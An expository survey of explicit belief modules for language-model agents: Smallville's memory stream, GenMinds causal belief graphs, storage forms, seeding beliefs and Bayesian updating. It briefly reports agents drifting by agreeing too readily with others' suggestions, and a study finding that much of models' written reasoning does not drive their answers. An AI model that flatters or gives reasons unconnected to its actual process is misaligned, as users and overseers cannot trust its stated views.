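# Explicit belief modules in language-model agents: building them and testing whether the beliefs last

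## What a belief module is and why researchers want one

A generative agent is a language model run with a memory and instructions so that it acts as a simulated person or works on a task over many steps. The language model, a program that continues text, is the agent's generator, meaning that it produces the agent's words and actions. Social scientists and planners use generative agents as stand-ins for people. They tell the agent to act as, for example, a renter, a shopkeeper or a coastal homeowner, then ask it a question or describe an event and read its response.

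A belief module is a store of beliefs that an agent consults before it speaks or acts, kept separate from the language model that generates its output. Most agents have no such store, so their beliefs exist only in the model and the text it is given. An agent can therefore back a housing policy in one conversation and oppose it in the next, even if nothing has happened in between to explain the change. Researchers draw on cognitive science, logic and probability theory to design belief modules, and they have to work out how to build the store and how to tell whether the beliefs in it last.

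### What the 2023 design stores

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced the name and the basic design in *Generative Agents*. They put 25 characters in a small game town called Smallville, all running on the gpt-3.5-turbo version of ChatGPT. That model is now long out of date, but the design is still useful for seeing what is missing.

Each character started as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for instance, is a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. From then on, it kept a memory stream, a running list in plain English of what the character did and saw, and recorded when each entry was created and last used.

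The stream soon outgrew what the model could take in at once, so a retrieval step chose which entries to paste into the prompt. It scored every entry on recency, importance and relevance, scaled each score to run from 0 to 1, and added the three with equal weight. The recency score was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the entry was last used. The model itself rated importance in whole numbers from 1 to 10, giving a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush on a date. To measure relevance, the model turned the entry and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that put texts of similar meaning close together, and the software calculated the cosine similarity between them.

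Two further steps, reflection and planning, added new entries to the stream. Reflection ran two or three times a game day. The model generated three questions that could be answered from the latest 100 entries, retrieved entries relevant to those questions, and wrote conclusions that cited the supporting entries by number. One conclusion, which cited four entries, was that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Planning divided the day into five to eight blocks, then divided those into hours and minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one.

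All of this is a record of what happened, plus some commentary. Reflections come closest to beliefs, since each is a general claim with its evidence attached. But the design has no step for revisiting a reflection when one of its supporting entries turns out to be false. A later reflection that contradicts an earlier one is added to the same list, and the retrieval score determines which of them is passed to the generator. None of the three parts of that score depends on whether an entry is still true.

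Park and colleagues' interviews with their characters show the consequences. When asked about a Valentine's Day party, the agent playing Tom was unsure there was one, yet remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella when he got there. Retrieval had found the entry about the conversation but missed the one about the party. In another sample of dialogue, Tom calls the mayoral candidate, Sam Moore, out of touch with the community. In a third, John reports that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam because they like his platform. These samples may come from different runs, so perhaps Tom never contradicted himself. But if both had happened in one run, the stream would hold both, and a researcher would have no entry to look up for Tom's opinion of Sam.

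Isabella's case is more worrying for anyone studying opinion. The other characters kept suggesting ideas for her party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. By the end she said she had a strong interest in English literature, which had no basis in her description. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training in following instructions had made the characters too cooperative. This is an early example of drift, a change in expressed belief that no evidence explains.

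Smallville did contain one structure of the missing kind: each character had a tree of the rooms and objects it had come across, recorded as it last saw them. The software updated a branch only when the character walked back into that area. A character could therefore have a specific false belief about the stove, and anyone could inspect that belief and know in advance that returning to the area would correct it. Park and colleagues built nothing like this for opinions.

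### Four places a belief could sit

If an agent plays a resident who opposes street cameras, that opposition could be stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. But every agent that runs on the same model shares those weights, and nobody can look up an opinion in them directly. Knowledge from the weights also leaks into characters who shouldn't have it. In Smallville, an agent named Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

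The opposition could also be written into the prompt as a line in the persona, the text description of who the agent should be, where anyone can read and change it. However, the generator then has to infer from the persona what the resident thinks of each new proposal, and small changes in wording can change the answer. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) describes this sensitivity in studies of games as different as the prisoner's dilemma and poker.

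A memory like Smallville's would store the resident's opposition to cameras only indirectly, in dated entries recording that the resident argued with a neighbour about cameras on Tuesday and read about a burglary on Thursday. The generator would have to infer the current opinion from whichever entries were retrieved. A belief module would store the opinion itself, for example as the claim "cameras on this street would do more harm than good" with a probability of 0.7, along with a procedure for updating that probability in response to news such as the burglary.

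Three marks set a belief module apart from the other places:

- It is readable. A researcher can find out what the agent holds about a question without asking the generator.
- It is editable. A researcher can change one belief, leave the rest alone, and run the agent on the result.
- It has a stated rule of change. Someone has written down in advance how new information alters the beliefs, so that a given starting point and a given piece of news lead to a result that others can check.

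Personas and memory streams can both be read and edited, but a persona has no rule for how it changes, and a memory stream's only rule is to add entries. A model's weights change by a precise rule during training, but nobody can read an opinion from them or edit one cleanly. Having a rule for change is a matter of degree, because a designer can always write "ask the language model to revise this belief in light of the news", which specifies a procedure but leaves its outcome as unpredictable as before.

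The definition does not require the beliefs to be true, consistent or typical of people, and it allows them to be stored as numbers, sentences or diagrams. It is narrower than some uses of the term, such as that of Feng and colleagues, who apply "belief module" to any research on what models believe internally and how those beliefs can be strengthened or revised. Their usage includes much that nobody can read or edit. Adding a module does not remove the beliefs held in the generator's weights, its prompt and, usually, a memory, and any of these can make its output differ from what the module holds.

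### The argument for building one

In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for giving simulated people explicit beliefs. They criticise a style of simulation they call "demographics in, behavior out", in which researchers give the model an age, a job and a neighbourhood and collect an opinion.

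Researchers who want a belief module start from the premise that plausible output does not show structured belief. The common ways of making agents more lifelike (personas, training on human ratings, asking the model to write out its reasoning) all reward text that sounds right. So did the Smallville evaluation, in which 100 people ranked interview answers by how believable they were. The full design ranked above its stripped-down versions and above answers that crowdworkers had written in character. But a believable answer can come from an agent like Tom, who is unsure whether a party is happening yet knows what he is supposed to do there.

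Li and colleagues list several failures that fluent text can hide. An agent may support a policy in one scenario and oppose it in another without having revised its position in between. They write that most models, when asked "What if surveillance were community-led?", paraphrase their earlier position. Agents given a demographic label fall back on stereotypes, and groups of agents settle on a bland middle position that none of them reached through argument. They illustrate this last failure with a town hall on flood insurance, where renters, planners and coastal residents all end up supporting one subsidy plan and nobody mentions displacement or lost income. They report no data from such a town hall. *Beyond Demographics* (2024), which compared agents' opinions with survey data, offers some outside support for the point about demographic labels. It notes that role-play from demographic information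 often fails to make agents more human-like.

The premise is logically sound but weaker than Li and colleagues sometimes need, because a model can have structure that its output doesn't show. Its weights might contain quite orderly information about how people connect cameras with crime.

The next premise is that in social simulations, how people reach a judgment is often more important than the judgment itself, as Li and colleagues say. A city that tests a policy on simulated residents, for example, wants to know what would change their minds, so it needs the reasons behind their views as well as the views. The premise seems right for a planner choosing between versions of a policy, but much less so for someone who wants to forecast next month's poll. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a rival view in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They hold that simulation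 can deliver on its promise if researchers solve five tractable problems, and they point to richer context in prompts and further training on social-science data. If agents improved in that way predicted people's reactions to new policies well, the remaining case for a belief module would be that auditors can inspect it. That is useful, but it is a smaller claim than the one in Li and colleagues' title.

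The last premise comes from cognitive science. Li and colleagues adopt the view that human reasoning is causal (people think about what causes what), compositional (they reuse pieces of reasoning across topics) and revisable (they change their minds when they learn something). For example, a resident who has already thought about density and about transit can combine those thoughts when considering a plan for housing near stations. An agent that simulates such a person should therefore have beliefs with the same three properties. Li and colleagues call this goal reasoning fidelity and divide it into measurable parts: whether an observer can trace how a belief arose, whether the belief changes predictably when circumstances do, and whether the same pieces of reasoning recur across topics.

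If people reason causally, a good simulation of them should behave as though it does too, but a neural network could perhaps do that without an explicit diagram. Li and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their approach fits both symbolic and neural systems. The premise justifies an explicit belief store only if researchers also need to inspect the beliefs.

### What the proposed design would do

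The Generative Minds (GenMinds) proposal gives each agent a causal belief graph, a diagram with concepts as nodes and influences as arrows, built from an interview with a real person. The agent works out its opinions by intervention, which means setting one node to a value and calculating the effects on the others.

In the worked example, a participant says that openness about how cameras are used helps investigations, which lowers crime and makes the public safer. The participant also says that people worry less about privacy when they know what happens to their data. When Li and colleagues set transparency to "high", the probability of privacy concern falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposing surveillance falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

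Because the structure is explicit, a reader can check these numbers against each other. Suppose transparency affected opposition only by way of privacy concern. Write $a$ for the probability of opposition among people with the concern and $b$ for the probability among people without it. A change in the concern then moves opposition by

$$\Delta P(\text{opposition}) = (a-b)\,\Delta P(\text{concern}).$$

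Since $a$ and $b$ are probabilities, $a-b$ cannot exceed 1, so opposition cannot fall by more than concern does. In the example, however, opposition falls by 0.5 and concern by 0.4. Either part of the fall comes through a second route, presumably the one through crime and safety, or the figures are only illustrative. Li and colleagues give no conditional probabilities that would show which is true. Nobody could run this check on an opinion that a persona-prompted agent simply stated.

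Both the June 2025 preprint and the published NeurIPS version propose a design and report no test of a built system. The NeurIPS version describes GenMinds as "a conceptual modeling paradigm". The surveillance numbers illustrate the idea, and the accompanying benchmark, RECAP, is also a plan for an evaluation. The paper leaves open whether agents with causal belief graphs would simulate real people more accurately than agents given a well-written persona.

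### Two objections

Li and colleagues consider the objection that people are incoherent too. People hold contradictory views and shift with context, so an agent with tidy beliefs might be a worse copy of a person. They reply that an agent need not be perfectly consistent, but it should be able to show how someone comes to hold conflicting views and what would resolve the conflict. They call this "grounded incoherence". They argue that human contradictions have a history, whereas models produce contradictions "without memory, deliberation, or causal record".

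This answers the strong form of the objection. A belief module can hold two conflicting claims on purpose, each with its own source, and a researcher can see that they conflict. The contrast between people and models is less well supported. It fits an agent that has only a persona, but Smallville's characters had a memory and kept pointers to their evidence. Li and colleagues cite only one work, an unpublished manuscript, for the claim that human contradictions are meaningful. Some human inconsistency is also probably noise, since a person asked the same question twice may give different answers for no reason worth modelling. If so, an agent whose every reversal came with a history would be too orderly, and only measurements of how often real people waver could show by how much.

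Another objection is that people rationalise too. They often decide first and find their reasons afterwards, so a model that makes up a justification after the fact may be doing the same. Li and colleagues reply that they object only to rationalisation with no connection to structured belief. Human justifications, however imperfect, still draw on a person's memories, values and sense of cause and effect.

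There is evidence for a milder version of this in language models. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, but a good share of the steps did matter. The questions came from mathematics benchmarks, and a model's reasons for a mathematical answer may work differently from its reasons for an opinion.

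The reply is nearly circular when applied to people. The objection was that their stated reasons may not be what moved them, and the reply is an assertion that the two are connected. The problem also affects GenMinds itself, because its graphs come from what people say in interviews. Suppose a resident opposes cameras out of a general distrust of the police but talks about data storage when asked why. The graph will contain data storage, so the agent will change its mind when storage rules change, even though the resident will not. This is the more serious of the two objections, and the paper has no answer to it.

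One advantage of explicit beliefs is that when an agent calculates its position from a graph, an auditor can follow the graph to see how the agent reached that position. This would make the agent easier to understand than the person it represents, but it isn't evidence that the agent resembles that person.

### When does something count as a belief?

So far "belief" has meant whatever a designer writes into the store, but philosophers use the word more strictly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that a state should meet to count as a belief, each a matter of degree. The conditions are meant for states inside a model, which are the patterns of activity that arise as it processes a sentence. To read these states, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that takes the pattern as input and predicts whether the model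 treats the sentence as true.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone proves little, though. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had scored above 80% on common facts and tested them on sentences containing "not". Accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not found the model's view of what is true.

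Coherence means that a model's beliefs fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. The method of measuring beliefs should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful, which is all they think people have. Uniformity means that the same method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.

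Use requires that the model rely on the state when it produces text. Researchers can test this by changing the state. Suppose a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model starts to recommend a newspaper instead, the state affects its advice.

Some of these standards are easier to meet with a belief module than with a model's internal states, and others are harder. Uniformity is almost automatic, since the designer picks one format for every belief. Coherence depends on the rule for updating beliefs and on whether anything checks the results. When an agent plays a person, accuracy has to mean matching that person's beliefs, including the false ones. Use becomes the hardest standard to meet, because an internal state is at least part of the machinery that produces the text, while a module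 sits outside it. The generator can receive a clear list of beliefs and still write something that doesn't reflect them.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the four standards apply at a single moment, so they don't test whether beliefs last. People's beliefs mostly stay the same from day to day and change in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require this of models, because philosophers disagree about such requirements and an ordinary model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. They add that the question may matter more for systems with persistent memory. A belief module is such a system, and its designers mainly hope for persistence, meaning that a belief stays the same across wordings, scenarios and time when no relevant evidence has arrived.

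## Choosing the form of beliefs and supplying the first ones

A designer has to choose a form for storing a belief, and that form limits what anyone can change later. Suppose a resident opposes street cameras, mainly because the council won't say who sees the footage, but accepts that cameras might deter burglars. The table shows that view in five forms, with invented numbers.

| Form | The resident's view | Use it suits |
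|---|---|---|
| Sentence with a strength from 1 to 5 | "Nobody will tell us who sees the footage": 5. "Cameras deter burglars": 2 | A short list of convictions that goes straight into a prompt |
| Stance | −0.6 on "the city should put cameras on this street" | Following opinion across a large population |
| Probability distribution | Cameras cut burglary a lot: 0.2. A little: 0.5. Not at all: 0.3 | Questions that evidence can settle |
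| Causal belief graph | Openness about footage → less worry about privacy → less opposition. Cameras → fewer burglaries → less opposition | "What if" questions about a policy |
| Record | Name: footage access. Value: undisclosed. Source: council meeting. Confidence: 0.8 | Agents that work on tasks, and audits |

### What each form keeps and loses

A sentence can hold anything the resident can put into words, and the generator can read it directly. The number beside it is easy to collect but also easy to misread. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people about cameras, housing and healthcare and had them rate stock reasons from 1 to 5. The instructions in the housing survey were to score how much a factor mattered, whether it counted for or against, so a 5 for property values doesn't show whether the person expects them to rise or fall. A list of sentences also doesn't record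 how they are connected. If the resident learns that burglars ignore cameras, somebody has to read the whole list to see what else should change, and a list of 20 sentences contains 190 pairs that might conflict.

A stance takes the least work to maintain. *SCIOMIND* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of policy debates, stores one number between −1 and +1 for each agent and topic and updates it with a fixed formula. It counts an average above 0.25 as support and one below −0.25 as opposition. But a stance includes no reasons, so nobody can tell from it what would change the resident's mind. A resident with a stance of 0 could have never thought about cameras or could be torn between two strong views.

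A probability distribution separates those two people. Give each hypothesis $h$ a value $v_h$, with −1 for "cameras do harm", 0 for "they do nothing" and +1 for "they do good", and let $p_h$ be its probability. The stance is then the average

$$s=\sum_h p_h v_h.$$

Someone with no idea might give each hypothesis a probability of one third, while someone torn might give harm and good one half each. Both have a stance of 0, but their distributions differ. To use distributions, the designer has to find hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility. If the resident later wonders whether cameras just push burglars into the next street, the designer must move probability from the old hypotheses to the new one. The designer also has to estimate how likely each piece of news would be under every hypothesis. This is manageable for the effect on burglary, but it makes little sense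 for a conviction such as "being filmed is an insult".

Some researchers represent a belief as a probability distribution without storing it. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) takes an agent's belief from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next piece of text when labeling a statement correct, incorrect or neither. Such a number is a readout, meaning the belief that an agent's output expresses, and it can change whenever the prompt changes.

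A causal belief graph records the reasons for a view and shows what would change it. In the HugAgent format, each concept has a label, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a list of the interview answers that support it. Each link also has a confidence, plus a number from −1 to +1 for its direction and strength. Using one number per link simplifies a full probabilistic graph, which needs a probability for every combination of causes, so a concept with $k$ yes-or-no causes needs $2^k$ of them. Five causes of opposition would take 32 probabilities, too many to collect in an interview. One number per link is practical to collect, but it can't describe a resident who would accept cameras only if the police don't run them and the footage is deleted within two days.

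A record preserves the source of a belief, so if the council corrects what it said at the meeting, the designer can find every belief that cites that statement. Records don't show how beliefs relate to one another unless they include pointers, and they depend on consistent names. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which an agent calculates how long the runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to cover the distance to the Moon. The records for the distance and for his speed are both named "target_entity", so a search by name could not tell them apart.

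Designers can also combine forms. A HugAgent graph is partly a set of records, since its concepts and links point back to particular answers. A graph can also include a stance as one of its nodes.

### What the borrowed theories fix

Designers often make the beliefs one part of a larger agent design based on a theory from philosophy or cognitive science. Readers can't reliably infer what the program does from the name of the theory.

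In belief-desire-intention theory, which Lawton and colleagues credit to Rao and Georgeff, beliefs are the agent's picture of the world, desires are goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent revises its beliefs as it perceives new things, generates desires from those beliefs, filters the desires to select its intentions, and acts on them.

Lawton and colleagues built this cycle into a question-answering program at the University of Utah. A language model turns the question into concrete beliefs, each with a name, value, unit and source, and abstract ones such as "task requires computing a ratio". It then writes an intention with a success condition, such as the agent having a belief named "final_answer", which ordinary code can check by looking for the record. The theory therefore determines which kinds of record exist, the order of the steps and when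 the agent may stop, but it does not ensure that the beliefs are true, since a wrong value under the right name passes the check.

The program answered five of 53 test questions (9.4%) in a single pass and seven (13.2%) when it could retry over several rounds. Lawton and colleagues identify web search and tool use as the main bottleneck, so these scores are weak evidence of whether explicit beliefs help.

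Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, use the same three terms much more loosely. Their system, SOCASIM, simulates cooperation among older people in China. It gives a language model the agent's belief, desire and intention, along with its social position and memory, and the model returns an action. "Belief" here combines background facts such as education with cues from the current round, and the model could receive the same information without the three labels.

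When Ling and colleagues removed this component, cooperation fell by 71.6%. The agents needed something in it, but the test removed the decision step along with the belief, desire and intention labels. To show that the division into these three parts matters, they would have to compare it with a prompt that has the same content undivided. SCIOMIND follows the theory even more loosely, with Yang and colleagues citing "BDI models of human memory" as inspiration for a store of episodes, facts, routines and reflections.

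Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, compare architectures by what their parts do, which is more informative than comparing vocabulary. In belief-desire-intention agents and some other older designs, the agent generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders whether to keep it, demote it to a candidate or drop it. ReAct, an influential method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, has no explicit commitment step. Wray and colleagues also found that mainstream agents did not yet use reconsideration. By this standard, the Utah program makes real commitments but only partly reconsiders them. It replaces a plan that fails, but it sets its intention before the loop begins and keeps it until the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts.

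CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents) is a framework for organising such designs. Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *COGENT* as covering memory, internal and external actions, and decision making. In those terms, a belief module is part of memory, and revising a belief is an internal action. A designer can use this to decide where to connect the module, but not to choose among the five forms.

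COGENT simulates people using a desktop computer. Chi and colleagues modelled its specialised processes, which exchange explicit records, on ACT-R, a long-standing theory of human cognition that researchers run as software. The steps follow the order of Norman's action cycle, a 1986 account of how people move from a goal to an action and then interpret the result. Five modules observe the screen, interpret it, manage the intention, choose an action and carry it out. They share three stores: a memory of facts and procedures, a model of the current situation, and a list of traits and states such as carefulness and frustration.

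The program also limits the information each step receives. The module that chooses an action receives remembered procedures and the controls that the simulated user noticed, but not the original screenshot. The code thus enforces the psychological assumption that a user who overlooks a button can't choose to click it. Language models still make the judgements within the modules.

Chi and colleagues tested the stores by editing them. With an empty memory, the simulated user needed six inputs to open the file manager. With knowledge of the icons in memory, it clicked the right one at once. Each condition was run only once. In a larger test, COGENT matched 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions, against 53.7% for a standard computer-use agent told to simulate a user. The gain is modest and concerns icons and menus. COGENT's memory could hold a resident's view of cameras as a fact, but these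 tests don't show whether the agent would argue like the resident.

### From an interview to a graph

GenMinds builds its graphs from interviews, and HugAgent, from the same group, includes a working interviewer.

The software uses a language model to ask the questions. The graph starts with a single node for the person's stance. The software asks open questions, such as "Tell me more about public safety", until it has three anchors, which are concepts that recur in the answers or seem central to the person's reasoning. It then tries to link any isolated anchor to the stance, for example by asking how privacy protection affects support for surveillance. After that, it looks for causes of the anchors and asks how strong particular links are.

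In the camera example from Li and colleagues, the software turns two answers into links. From the first answer, that surveillance "can reduce crime by aiding investigations with more transparency", it extracts a chain in which transparency affects the crime rate, which affects public safety. From the second answer, about privacy, it adds a link from transparency to privacy.

Next, the software joins links that share a concept. Transparency now has arrows to privacy and the crime rate, and the crime rate has an arrow to public safety. Neither answer includes a link to opposition, so the fall in opposition that Li and colleagues calculate must depend on other parts of the graph.

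The last step assigns confidence. GenMinds bases it on how densely the links occur or how much the person emphasises them. HugAgent gives a formula for the probability of a link from concept $i$ to concept $j$:

$$P(v_j\mid v_i)=\sigma(w_1 s_{\text{causal}}+w_2 s_{\text{linguistic}}+w_3 s_{\text{motif}}).$$

The first score rises when the answer uses explicitly causal words, the second measures the model's confidence in the structure it found, and the third measures how well the link matches earlier patterns of reasoning. The weights $w$ set how much each score counts, and the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

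This formula has no constant term, so even a link that scores zero on all three counts gets a probability of 0.5. If the weights are positive and the scores can't be negative, no link can fall below that. The formula also treats confidence that the person asserted a link as if it were the strength of the link, although HugAgent's storage format has separate fields for the two. If a resident says clearly that cameras cut crime "a tiny bit", the link should get high confidence and a weak effect.

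The third score is the most troubling for a method meant to capture individuals, because it gives more weight to links that resemble other people's reasoning. An unusual reason therefore gets less weight, even when the resident states it plainly.

### Invented links, missing links and loops

The chain extracted in the camera example is missing a link. The participant first claimed that surveillance reduces crime, but the chain begins with transparency. An agent with only the extracted links could not infer that removing the cameras might raise crime.

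Letting a language model guess the missing links would introduce new errors. In one of HugAgent's tests, models read part of a person's interview and predicted whether that person thought one factor raised or lowered another. The best models were right about 78% of the time, a rate that would give more than one in five guessed links the wrong direction. Always choosing the most common answer scored 66%. People who answered again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 85% of the time, though that figure comes from only 13 people.

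Invented links are easy to find in a sample interview about denser housing, which HugAgent presents as simulated or anonymised. The participant remarks in passing that newcomers should be considerate because it's "just basic human decency". The software turns the phrase into a concept and later asks how basic human decency affects support for denser housing. It also asks about the influence of a concept called "Negative Effect", apparently taken from the wording of the interview, and the participant replies that people call it a negative effect because it is bad.

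The form of the questions makes this worse. The interviewer repeatedly asks whether an effect is positive or negative and how strong it is, without offering "no effect" as an answer. A cooperative participant will often supply a link they had never considered. The sample also has separate questions about crime and safety, although the participant uses the two words for the same worry. If both become causes of opposition, the graph counts that worry twice.

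Loops cause a different kind of error, because the software may interpret a person's beliefs correctly and still be unable to store them. GenMinds and HugAgent both use directed acyclic graphs, in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. This lets a program calculate effects in order, from causes to consequences. But a resident may think that fear of crime leads to more cameras and that seeing cameras makes people more afraid. The graph can hold an arrow for only one of these beliefs, so the simulation will omit either the effect of fear on demand for cameras or the effect of cameras on fear.

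Adding dates to the concepts can remove this loop, so that fear this year leads to cameras, which lead to fear next year. The graph then needs a copy of each concept for every period, and the interviewer has to ask how long each effect takes.

The way participants were selected introduces another distortion. Li and colleagues began with more than 120 participants and kept 54 after quality checks, one of which removed interviews that yielded fewer than five concepts. This check makes sense for a dataset about reasoning, but a simulated town built from that dataset would have too few residents who hold a strong opinion for only one reason, or for no reason they can name.

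### Cheaper sources of first beliefs

Interviews are also expensive. Li and colleagues paid participants more than $8,350, or about $155 for each person they kept. The alternatives cost less, but each leaves more for the designer or the model to fill in.

Survey answers are the closest substitute. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) pairs every human participant with an agent and gives the agent that person's familiarity with the topic, starting stance, demographic details and answers to personality questions. This sets the agent's starting stance on the question accurately, but as a number without the person's reasons, so it suits beliefs stored as a stance better than beliefs stored as a graph.

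Another method is to write seed arguments that lead to the desired opinion. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), the model that plays the agents also writes these arguments, for five levels of opinion on each of twelve topics. Two agents with the same numerical opinion can therefore begin with slightly different arguments. But these are the arguments the model tends to produce, so a resident who objects to cameras because of one bad encounter with a security guard would get a standard argument about privacy.

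Social media is a large source of real people's words. SCIOMIND seeds each agent's memory from a collection of posts, in records that include a stance, the platform and an importance score. The software fills in much of the rest statistically. If a profile has no personality scores, it draws them from a distribution for the agent's group. For example, average conscientiousness is 0.8 among government agents and 0.5 among citizens. If a profile has no stance, the software tries to infer one from the agent's stored beliefs and text, and if that fails, assigns one to meet a quota. Yang and colleagues can produce a balanced debate this way, but some of the starting opinions don't come from real people.

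An agent may also fail to adopt the stance it is given. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) took starting stances from real users' posting histories and checked whether the agents' posts expressed them. The agents scored 0.68 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that weights each stance equally and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.39 for the baseline. Giving agents a profile helped a lot, but many posts still did not match the assigned stance.

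Demographic personas require the least information from real people, so the designer has to supply the most. Ling and colleagues drew the age, income, education and similar traits of 200 agents from a Chinese national survey. They set each agent's trust by rule, highest towards its own social group and lowest towards distant ones. The agents' demographics are realistic, but their first beliefs about other people come from the designers' theory. Letting the model infer opinions from the demographics is no safer, because personas do not reliably produce the views that real people start with.

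Some experiments don't need realistic starting beliefs. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which studies how groups of agents come to agree, spreads 25 agents over seven stances so that the two sides balance and the average is zero. Any later shift in the average comes from the discussion or from the model's own bias.

To separate those two causes, a researcher needs to measure the model's default stance, without a belief supplied in the prompt. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does this for 55 policy statements, with no persona, starting belief or social feed in the prompt. The same check would be useful for any belief module. If a resident's stored stance is −0.6 and the model's default is about +0.5, the resident is likely to drift in the positive direction.

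### Starting from measured belief networks

Nobody can interview a resident about everything, so it would help if a few known beliefs could predict the rest. *Beyond Demographics*, by Chuang and colleagues, tested this in 2024 with a survey in which 564 Americans had rated 64 statements from "certainly false" to "certainly true". A statistical method called factor analysis had grouped the statements into nine clusters, and ratings within each cluster tended to rise and fall together. One cluster contained beliefs about ghosts and the supernatural, and another covered partisan questions such as gun control.

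Chuang and colleagues made an agent for each respondent and gave it that person's opinion on the most typical statement in a cluster. They then asked the agent for its opinions on the other statements and measured the average distance from the person's real answers, on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. With demographic details alone, ChatGPT's average error was 1.70 points, no better than the 1.68 with no information about the person. Adding one opinion from the same cluster to the demographics cut the error to 1.34. With an opinion from a different cluster instead, the error was 1.67.

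When Chuang and colleagues also included a reversed version of the seed statement with the opposite rating, the error rose only to 1.41, so the agents were not just repeating the rating they had received. The improvement varied widely by topic. For ChatGPT, the error on supernatural beliefs fell from 2.58 to 1.26. On partisan topics, which are closer to a dispute about cameras, it fell only from 1.41 to 1.34. All four models in the study improved by between 0.02 and 0.13 points on those topics. These models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones.

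The researchers used the human network to choose which opinion to supply and to predict where it would have an effect, but the agent received only text in its prompt, not a belief module. Whatever connected ghosts with astrology was in the model's weights. The network shows which beliefs tend to occur together across a population. These correlations don't establish that one belief causes another or that a particular resident connects them. Copying them into a causal belief graph as arrows would create many unsupported links.

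*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) measured how far the initial beliefs of people and models were from those of the peers they chose for their network. The distance was consistently slightly larger for models. An agent that starts with the same beliefs as a person could therefore still choose different peers and be influenced by them.

HugAgent's results agree with those of Chuang and colleagues on how far one belief helps predict others. When GPT-4o read a person's interview on the same topic, it predicted that person's beliefs correctly 74.7% of the time. With the person's interview on a different topic, accuracy fell to 58.6%, about the same as the 58.5% it achieved from demographics alone. Qwen2.5-32B still benefited slightly from the different-topic interview, scoring 55.8% with it and 50.9% from demographics alone. An interview about cameras is therefore a poor basis for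 an agent's views on housing. Designers could instead use measured belief networks to plan the interviews, asking first about the most typical belief in each cluster and using the remaining questions to learn the resident's own reasons.

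## Changing a belief by the weight of evidence

Once an agent has its first beliefs, the designer has to decide how far each piece of news should move them. Bayes' rule gives the standard answer for probabilities. It is easiest to work with in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

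The first term on the right is how strongly the agent believed the claim before the news. The second compares the probability of the news if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. News that is equally likely either way leaves the belief unchanged, however dramatic it is.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 0.2 probability that cameras cut burglary, then hears that burglaries fell on a nearby street after cameras went up. A fall has a probability of 0.6 if cameras work and 0.3 if they don't, since burglary rates vary anyway. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, so the report doubles the resident's odds from 1:4 to 1:2 and raises the probability to 0.33. The same news from a second street raises it to 0.5, and from a third to 0.67. Each report adds 0.69 to the log-odds, and the order of the reports makes no difference.

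This addition works only if the reports are independent. If the second report is a newspaper story about the first street, it contains no new evidence, and a program that adds it anyway will wrongly raise the probability to 0.5.

Designers could leave the calculation to the language model, but some evidence suggests that models do it badly. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B during two-player poker. The beliefs were slightly closer to the probabilities given by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's actions. The model also showed severe base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common each kind of hand is. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

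### From a message to a stance

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner et al., 2026) calculates changes in belief outside the language model. It simulates debates in which each agent has a stance from −1 to +1 on one proposition. When an agent receives a message, the software extracts the arguments, judges their strength, merges near-duplicates, recalculates the agent's stance and produces a reply.

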